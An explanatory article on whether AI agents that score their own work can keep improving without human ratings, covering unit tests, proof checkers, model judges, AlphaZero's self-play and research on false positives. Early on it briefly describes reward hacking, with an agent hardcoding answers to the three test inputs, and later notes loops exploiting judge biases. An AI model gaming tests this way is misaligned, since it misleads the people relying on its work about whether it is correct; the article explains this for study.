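# Can AI agents that score their own work improve indefinitely without human feedback?

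## How an agent can score its own work

An AI agent is a system that takes actions or produces work to achieve a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and code that let the model run programs, edit files and continue from one step to the next. An agent can improve its work through a self-improvement loop, in which it makes an attempt, a scorer automatically rates the attempt, and the agent keeps or learns from whatever scored well before trying again. The scorer may be the rules of a game, software that checks mathematical proofs, a set of tests for a program, or another language model.

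*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that needs no ongoing human annotation or correction. The paper gives two reasons for the interest in such processes. People rate work slowly and at some expense, and they may have little to teach a system that already matches them. The definition allows help from outside checkers and other models, so "self" means only that the process runs unattended once somebody has started it. Human feedback, in this usage, means people's judgments of particular outputs. It doesn't include choosing the goal or writing the tests beforehand, though people do that work too.

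### An example: the median

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The person also supplies three unit tests, which are short programs that each run the function on a chosen input and check the result.

| Input | Correct median | First draft | Second draft |
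| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `[3]` (tested) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `[2,1,3]` (tested) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `[5,1,4,2,3]` (tested) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| `[1,2,3,4]` (not tested) | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

The first draft returns the middle element of the unsorted list and passes one of three tests. The agent sees from the failures that the draft returned a 1 instead of a 2, so it adds a line that sorts the list first. The second draft passes all three tests, and the loop stops.

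The function is still wrong. All three test lists have an odd length, so none of them tests the rule about averaging. Because the function gets a full score, the agent has no reason to change it, however many more rounds it runs. A wrong attempt that the scorer accepts, like this one, is called a false positive.

This mistake was unintentional. A different draft could also get full marks by recognising the three test lists and returning 3, 2 and 3 without computing anything. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score should measure. Researchers have found trained models doing this.

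### What the loop changes

Only the function got better in this example. The model behind it stayed the same, and next week's request for a median may well start from the same first draft. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, argue that the important boundary is the object that the loop updates, wherever the criticism comes from. They write one round of improvement as

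X(k+1) = I(k) applied to X(k) and Φ(k)

where k counts the rounds, X is the thing under modification, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes and selects among them. X can be a single output, like the median function. It can also be the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, or the agent's own program.

Loops often change the model's weights through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard reward for code as 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the first median draft would score 0, the same as an empty file. One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's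 average. If two attempts of eight pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below, so the update makes the choices behind the successes more likely and those behind the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A training loop therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

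An agent can change its own program without changing its weights, by rewriting its instructions, adding a tool, or saving a procedure that worked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that a refined output helps only with the current task, while changes to the program accumulate. Mistakes accumulate too. If the agent had saved its faulty second draft as a reusable tool, every later program that called it would have the same fault.

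An agent can also improve the process it uses to make improvements, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that this happens automatically, since an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

### Scorers, from the strictest to the loosest

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers such as proof checkers as the best scorers, then the results of running code, then learned judges, and last the model's own confidence. They observe that self-improvement gets weaker in roughly this order, though they call it a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

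Game rules also belong at the top. The rules of chess or Go determine the winner without error and with little computation, which let AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learn from games against itself. But a win over a weak opponent counts as much as a win over a strong one, and the final result does not show which move earned the win.

A proof checker is software that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer generally has to check it. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. Nobody has to read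 those lines to trust the result, provided that the checker works and the theorem stated at the top is the intended one.

The second condition causes more trouble than one might expect. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, cautions that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement without error. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ, so the statement is false and an agent could search forever for a proof. Other errors can make the task too easy or replace it with a different one. The same post reports that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI results, the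 accompanying Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and the software could certify the fault in 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts don't give an error rate because the collections overlap.

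Checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple arithmetic rule brings every positive whole number down to 1. Lean accepted the disproof because of a programming error in its checker. Lean's creator reports that his team pushed a fix one hour after receiving a minimal example (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean has since gained four more checkers, two of which come with formal proofs of their own correctness (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). If the user runs them all, a false proof now has to get past several independent programs.

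Ordinary software rarely comes with a proof. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run and reports errors that prevent this, such as a missing bracket or a misspelt name. Both median drafts would compile. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists compilation above unit tests in reliability. That makes sense if reliability means that the result does not depend on somebody's choice of inputs, but compilation also checks much less.

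Unit tests check what a program does, but only on the inputs that somebody thought of. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, and found a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had missed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the average share of incorrect programs that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%.

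Even a 2% false-positive rate matters in a loop, because a loop makes many attempts. If each wrong program had an independent 2.11% chance of passing, a hundred wrong programs would produce at least one false positive about 88% of the time. Real errors are less random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes test suites that accept the same wrong programs every time, so rerunning the tests does not help. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for programs that have already passed. It submitted 216 repaired programs that had passed their tests to the fuller hidden tests of LeetCode, a programming-practice site, and only 4 failed. Even a complete set of tests for correct results would not measure other qualities programmers care about, such as security, readability and ease of maintenance, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024)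 notes.

Tests also supply the usual measure of coding ability, pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. For each problem the model makes n attempts, of which c are correct, and

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. (The tempting shortcut 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 67%, and the paper shows that it runs low on average.) The gap between 20% and 78% is what a perfect scorer could gain by picking the right attempt out of five, with no change to the model at all. A scorer with false positives would gain less.

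Many tasks come without tests, so the agent may write its own. *BACE* (2026) explains that passing these tests means less because a test may be too trivial to expose an error in the code, or may itself expect a wrong answer. Generated checks can also be too strict. In *Veritas* (2026), on a benchmark of command-line tasks, automatically generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the official checks more often accepted wrong work.

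A model judge grades an attempt, and it can score essays, plans and anything else a model can read. Chen and colleagues cite about 80% agreement with human raters, but also known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position, and the judge's own writing. A loop that optimises against such a judge will eventually find these biases. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends at least using a different model as the judge, so that the agent does not approve its own work.

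The weakest signal an agent can use is the model's own confidence. Checking it takes almost no extra computation, and it sometimes works. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checks were clearly useful for several models on a set of science questions, but much less reliable on questions that invite common misconceptions. In a loop, a confident mistake earns a high score and so becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues also had models criticise their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of change from round to round fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rewording. Adding a single verification step in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

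### What people still supply

Even without human ratings, the loop depends on a good deal of human work. Somebody chose the median as the goal, picked the model, wrote the three tests and decided that passing them was enough. Before the loop began, the model had learned from human writing and, in most cases, from human ratings too. The fault in the finished function also came from a human choice, which was to test it only on three lists of odd length.

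Macedo describes what a person gives an unattended coding agent: a trigger that starts the work, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule, and a memory that lasts between rounds. Of the fifty published loops he examined, half relied mainly on deterministic checks, 22% on a model judge, and only one on human approval. So practitioners avoid rating outputs by hand and put their effort into writing the checks instead. Recent tools encourage this by letting the agent decide when to stop, though a person still has to define what counts as finished. *Loop Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex gained goals with machine-checkable completion conditions in April 2026 and that Anthropic's Claude Code added a similar command in May.

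Human feedback can be hard to distinguish from advance preparation. If a person reads the second median draft, spots the fault and adds `[1,2,3,4]` as a fourth test, the next round looks fully automatic, but the new test contains a human judgment about a particular output. People have a similar role in most research. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study loops with an automatic scorer in which people still audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.

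### Four meanings of "indefinitely"

"Improve indefinitely" may mean that such a loop can surpass human level. This requires only finite progress, since even the best human chess players, for example, fall well short of perfect play. It also requires a scorer that still works on attempts better than any person could make. Game rules and proof checkers meet this requirement, but a human-trained judge may not.

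A stronger claim is that the loop keeps improving until it reaches the best possible score. In noughts and crosses, a program that never loses has reached that limit, because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. The median loop reached the best possible score in its second round with a faulty scoring function, so a top score is only as reliable as the function that assigns it.

Or the claim may be that improvement continues as long as someone adds computation. For example, an agent might fail 10% of its tasks and halve that rate with each tenfold increase in computation, to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. It would never stop improving, but its success rate would stay below 100%, and the third halving would take a thousand times the original computation. Well before any mathematical limit, such a loop would reach a plateau, where more computation brings little or no gain.

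Unlimited improvement would need a score without a maximum and an endless supply of tasks worth doing. The number of theorems an agent has proved has no maximum, but the agent could raise it forever by proving 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. The proof checker Lean would accept every proof, so something else has to determine which theorems are worth proving. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external scorer, and open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also revises the criteria by which it counts as better. In the open-ended case, no fixed standard remains outside the loop to show whether the system has improved.

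## The argument from games to unlimited improvement

Programs have learned board games by playing against themselves since the 1950s. One of the first, written by Arthur Samuel at IBM, played checkers (draughts). Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction", and an incomplete list of board features that might matter. The program had to work out whether each feature was good or bad and how much weight to give it.

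Samuel chose a game because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he remarked that many problems of economic importance lack such rules. He also saw that the result depended on how the programmer defined the goal. The program measured its progress mainly by counting pieces. If the programmer reversed the sign of that count, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Even a correct goal could be too vague. With two kings against one, nearly every move still allows a win, so a program that checks only whether it is winning may never finish the game. To address this, Samuel lowered the score slightly for each move of delay. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that a greatly improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

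Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, came much closer. It was a neural network that started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After each move, training shifted the network's previous estimate of the result towards its new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where people usually need 50 or 60. But the games still ended with a winner, so the network had a result to learn from. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position roughly matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had been trained on expert games. He then added features he had designed by hand for the earlier program, and the new version surpassed all previous backgammon programs. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie,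 a former world champion, by a single point.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also began with human knowledge. It first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random play and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

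AlphaZero then dropped most of what was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one algorithm that played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. That generality is the main reason to think the method might work outside games.

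### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs p and v. p gives a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. v estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The network's weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average for every move along the line. To choose which move to follow at each step, AlphaGo Zero's version of the search takes the one with the highest value of

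Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and "total visits" counts the tries of all moves from that position. The constant k sets how much the search explores. A move with a high P gets early visits, but the second part of the formula shrinks as N grows, so the move keeps getting visits only if its average stays high. The program also adds random noise to the probabilities at the starting position, so that the search may try any move.

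Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a capture, 0.3 to a quiet move and 0.2 to a retreat. The search then finds a strong reply to the capture, and of its 800 visits, 160 go to the capture, 560 to the quiet move and 80 to the retreat. Dividing by 800 gives the search's probabilities, π, which are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The program samples its move from these probabilities and plays on until the game ends, when the rules determine the result, z.

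Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's initial move probabilities were from the search's. Here it is −(0.2 log 0.5 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2), about 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly. The third term is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

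Neither target involves a human opinion, because the result z comes from the rules and π comes from a search that uses the rules to work out where each move leads. Once training has moved the network towards π, the next search starts from a better first guess and uses its simulations on better lines of play. Search makes the program much stronger. When Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play its first guess with no search, it ranked just below the original AlphaGo of 2015, whereas the same network with search ranked above every other program in the tournament.

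AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 44 million games generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-built evaluation rules, after four hours.

| Player | Human games in training? | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Lee Sedol | Won 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes | Top professionals, online | Won 60–0 |
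| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | No | AlphaGo, 2016 | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | No | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | No | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | No | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Won 61% of games |

The AlphaZero figures come from the later paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when given only a tenth as much thinking time.

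People still made some choices before the training games began, though nobody rated a move. The choices Silver and colleagues list are the rules, inputs shaped like the board, a noise level suited to the usual number of legal moves, and a maximum game length. Go also needed a different scoring rule, because the usual human ways of counting are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Both programs therefore trained under the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules.

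### The premises

The general argument from these programs to unlimited improvement needs five premises:

1. The goal has a complete specification.
2. The score is exact and cheap.
3. Search finds better moves than the current player would choose alone.
4. The opponent gets harder as the player improves.
5. The practice setting is the real one.

If all five hold, each round of training produces a stronger player. That player gives the next round a better starting point for the search and a tougher opponent, so improvement should continue for as long as someone pays for the computation.

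Board games meet most of these conditions by construction. A simulated game of Go is identical to a real one, and the rules determine the result immediately. Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, because a player that faces its own latest version should win about as often as it loses. Reinforcement learning on code has no built-in way to adjust difficulty. The rules of Go don't guarantee the premise about search, but Silver and colleagues say that the search's probabilities "usually" pick much stronger moves than the network alone, and the match results support this claim.

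Even in games, the premises don't quite support the conclusion, because a player can beat its predecessor without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses paper beats one that always chooses rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so three successive "improvements" lead back to the start. As a partial safeguard, AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this check and still improved, as its matches against outside programs confirm.

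Improvement at a game also has a limit. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and 839 of the 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish were drawn. As a player that trains against itself gets close to perfect, almost every game will be a draw, and the results will contain less information about which moves were better. So for chess the argument supports superhuman play, and perhaps play close to the best possible, but not endless improvement.

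### Which premises hold for programming

Programming is an obvious next candidate, because a computer can run the work and score it. As in games, practice is fairly close to real use. An agent can train with the same compiler and libraries that its users have, so a function that sorts a list correctly in training will do so afterwards. But training leaves out much of what surrounds a real program, such as users who change their minds and other people's code that changes without notice.

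The premises about the goal and the score hold only to the extent that the specification is complete and the tests are fast and accurate. Making an existing program faster without changing its output is a nearly complete goal, but "Build a booking system that our staff will like" leaves much unspecified. Tests for small functions run quickly, but those for a large product can take hours. Tests are also less exact than the rules of chess, which always determine whether a position is checkmate. The faulty median function, for example, passed all its tests.

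Search also has an equivalent: write several programs, run them all and keep the best. With a perfect scorer the gain can be large, as the pass@k example showed. But AlphaZero's search can also evaluate a half-finished game, whereas a half-finished program usually doesn't run, so the agent must either complete it or rely on the model's own estimate of its quality. Writing programs also involves more branches. AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, most of them illegal in any given position. GPT-2, an early language model, chose each fragment of text from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and even a short program contains hundreds of fragments. Experiments are needed to show whether search still produces better training targets under these conditions.

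The premise about the opponent has no direct equivalent in programming. A programming problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, and once the model solves it every time, training on it achieves nothing. Somebody has to supply harder problems, or the model has to write them itself. If the model writes them, something must also ensure that the problems are worth solving and that the expected answers are right.

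The five premises leave out one more difference. AlphaZero could start from random play because even two terrible players produce a winner or a draw, but random typing almost never produces a working program. Suppose the task is to complete a function that adds two numbers, and the answer is the ten-character line `return a+b`. A random typist using 95 printable characters would produce that line about once in 95¹⁰ tries, or 6 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tries per second, this would take around 1,900 years. Coding agents avoid this problem by starting from models that have already learned from human code.

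### The case for learning without limit

DeepMind's early claims about using its methods beyond games were fairly modest. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. They suggested that similar techniques might help with "other structured problems" such as protein folding, reducing energy consumption and searching for new materials.

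David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made a much broader case in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI is running out of high-quality human text, and that such text cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Similarly, if a person rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the person underrates. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions instead. One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

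For everyday tasks, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements, such as heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. These signals come from the world, which is an advantage over a rater's guess, but they don't fully specify the goal. A drug can lower a person's resting heart rate without making the person any fitter, and an agent that sought only the lower number would be pursuing the wrong goal, much as in Samuel's give-away checkers. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's reactions adjust which measurements count. That may well work, and it may need only a little of the user's time, but it reintroduces human feedback.

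Silver has since started a company to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*, that Silver was setting up Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, an investor in the company, describe its aim in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. In April 2026, Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that human data is like a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut. He said systems that learn for themselves are more like a renewable fuel because they can keep learning "forever, without limit". He also said he expects attempts to reach superintelligence through language models to fail.

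The comparison with games holds for the supply of experience, because an agent that acts in the world or in a simulation can always generate more. But more experience does not guarantee improvement. A program that never loses at noughts and crosses can keep playing new games forever with very little left to learn. Improving "without limit" therefore also requires an endless supply of harder tasks and a score that remains valid on all of them. Skipping pre-training also makes it harder to start, as the random typist illustrates. A superlearner would need an environment in which even clumsy first attempts earn different scores.

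### The "ChatGPT-Zero" objection

*Planning in LLMs*, a forum post from about the end of 2023, compares language models with AlphaGo and considers training a language model from scratch, with no human text. People could not usefully rank the gibberish such a model would first produce, so the post suggests that another language model might do the ranking. The most direct objection to the analogy came from a commenter, who replied that this would not produce anything like AlphaZero and later added that there could be no "ChatGPT-Zero" as such systems then stood.

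The commenter argues that AlphaZero improves by searching a perfect simulator. Go's game tree, meaning all the positions that can arise and the moves between them, contains everything there is to know about Go, so more computation also produces more data. A language model that grades language has no such tree. Its text refers to a world outside the text, and generating more text gives neither the model nor its grader new information about that world. The model being trained would more likely find strings of nonsense that the grader happens to score highly.

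The same commenter granted that models gain something from thinking at length and then training on their best answers, but said these gains ran out after two or three rounds because the model only got faster at reaching answers it could already reach. After that, it would stop progressing or degrade. It would also get worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, having learned to produce only those it already considered good. In Chen, Wang and Qu's test of self-criticism, the models ended up mostly rewording their answers, which fits the first part of this account.

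Another participant answered that improvement can continue as long as recognising a good output is easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that can check answers better than it can produce them can learn from its own attempts. The participant accepted that this gain has a limit, but saw no reason why it must be low in practice.

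A stronger reply applies specifically to code and formal proofs. When an agent runs a program, the computer returns a result that the model may not have predicted. That result follows from the program and the rules of the programming language, much as the outcome of a game of Go follows from the moves, so more computation provides more data here too. The commenter who raised the objection also treated theorem proving as a partial exception, though one with its own difficulties. The objection is therefore strong against a model that grades its own essays but much weaker against an agent with a compiler or a proof checker. The commenter's own proposal still involved people. It was a system that works out which unknown fact would settle the most open questions and then asks a person about it.

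The analogy between running code and playing Go is still incomplete. Every finished game of Go has a winner because the rules define the goal, but running a program only produces an output, which doesn't show whether that output is correct. If an agent runs the faulty median function on `[1,2,3,4]`, it learns for certain that the function returns 3, but not that the answer should have been 2.5.

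## What theory says about a learner that grades itself

The median agent's loop did not contain the rule about averaging, so the agent could never have found its own mistake. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) studies what a closed system, meaning one that receives no new information once it starts, would have to contain to keep improving. An observer outside the system judges whether the agent inside is getting better, but the agent never sees that judgment. It has to learn from a substitute, such as a reward function or a critic, that somebody built into the system beforehand.

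Schaul argues that such an agent can master any ability the observer cares about if three conditions hold:

- The feedback is informative enough and continues to agree with the observer's judgment.
- The agent's experience covers everything the observer cares about.
- The agent has enough capacity and computation.

Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that scores badly, but it can't correct the score itself. Coverage also matters, because even a scorer that ranks every good answer above every bad one is useful only if the agent produces a good answer at some point. Schaul sets resources aside as a temporary problem, assuming that computation will keep getting cheaper and more plentiful. The conditions help explain why a loop has stalled, but they don't predict how far a particular system will get, since nobody can say in advance how much coverage is enough.

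Schaul's example is a closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote. The system contains an agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection L of lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in C, and it can add statements of its own to L. Over time it might learn to break theorems into simpler parts, collect reusable lemmas, and prove a growing share of C, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops the system.

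The learner can't collect this reward by proving endless trivial sums like those described earlier, because a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 earns nothing unless somebody put that statement in C. But this also means a person decided which statements were worth proving. Schaul acknowledges in a footnote that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of getting feedback, since the proof checker supplies it.

Schaul finds no existing scorer that is adequate for language in general. Accuracy at predicting the next word has little to do with how people later use the model. Human preferences are the right standard, but collecting them makes the system depend on outside input. A model trained to imitate those preferences can run inside the system, but it is unreliable on text unlike its training data, and the agent can exploit its errors. Schaul proposes that agents play many narrow "language games", each with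 its own reliable scoring rule, while another critic judges which games are worth playing. He leaves open whether any measure could guide that choice reliably.

### How much accepted work is correct

A short calculation shows how accurate the feedback has to be. Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability p. The scorer accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong attempt with probability f, the false-positive rate. Correct, accepted attempts then make up pt of all attempts, and wrong, accepted attempts make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

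pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, and its scorer accepts all correct work (t = 1) and has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the scorer accepts 100 correct attempts and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted work is correct. On a harder problem, where the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the same scorer accepts 10 correct attempts and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted work is correct.

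| Success rate, p | Correct share if f = 5% | Correct share if f = 1% | Correct share if f = 0 | Highest f that keeps 90% correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 11% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 100% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 100% | 0.011% |

The last column shows why harder problems need better scorers. Each time the success rate falls by a factor of ten, the false-positive rate has to fall by about the same factor to keep the accepted work equally reliable. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reached a false-positive rate of 2.11% with extra tests. At a success rate of 1%, even that rate would mean that about two-thirds of the programs accepted for training were wrong.

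If f is zero, all accepted work is correct, however hard the problem. Rejecting correct work does less harm. If a proof checker ran out of time on half of all valid proofs, the agent would need twice as many attempts, but the checker would still accept no false proofs.

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so trying again cannot make accepted work more reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models attempt standard Python problems many times each, kept the programs that passed the usual unit tests, and checked those programs against a much larger set of tests. For some weaker models, a program that had passed the usual tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so those models could not catch up by trying again, even with unlimited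 computation.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave one point for each correct program and subtracted points for each false positive. Even when computation was free, the best score often came from fewer than ten attempts. Early attempts tend to solve the easy problems, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. It compared automatic and manual marking and found more false positives on harder problem sets. Generating more solutions did not close the gap between the two.

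The false-positive rate can also change as the agent improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more false positives among weaker models, because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a weak model succeeds 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model succeeds 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. The strong model's mistakes are four times as likely to pass, but it makes so many fewer of them that 95% of its accepted work is correct, compared with 83% for the weak model.

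Adding more model judges does not always help either. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it, a majority of three judges will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of this effect when judges have the same blind spots.

### What a model gains by grading its own answers

With no outside checker, a model has to judge its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the possible benefit with what they call the generation-verification gap. They have a model produce many answers, keep the ones that the model itself rates highly, and compare the average quality of the kept answers with the average quality of all of them:

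gap = J(kept answers) − J(all answers)

where J is the average score under the true standard, which the model cannot see. If each answer is simply right or wrong, then for a single problem the earlier formula gives

gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gap is positive only if the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and accepts its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. Song and colleagues also require that the updated model match the quality of the answers it learned from. The improvement in one round is then at least the gap minus any quality lost in training.

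They measured the gap by drawing 128 answers to each question from several families of models. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every model size, and sometimes negative. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, most models still gained nothing, but the largest gained a lot. For Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, accuracy was 9% over all answers and 26% over the kept ones. So even when checking is easier in principle, a model has to be able to check answers to benefit.

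Song and colleagues then repeated the process on school mathematics problems, training four sizes of one model on the answers they had kept. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, as the commenter who doubted "ChatGPT-Zero" had predicted. Part of the first round's gain came from some models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better reasoning. Over several rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, meaning that the model's typical answer improved but it lost some of the rare correct answers it used to find. The model probably could not recognise those answers as correct, so it trained itself out of giving them.

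*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains such gains as "sharpening". A model spreads its probability over many possible answers, and sharpening moves that probability onto the answers the model rates highest. In the simplest version, an answer's rating is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem 40% of the time and gives six other numbers 10% of the time each. After sharpening, it always answers 12. Its accuracy on that problem rises from 40% to 100% if 12 is correct, but falls from 10% to zero if one of the other numbers is correct.

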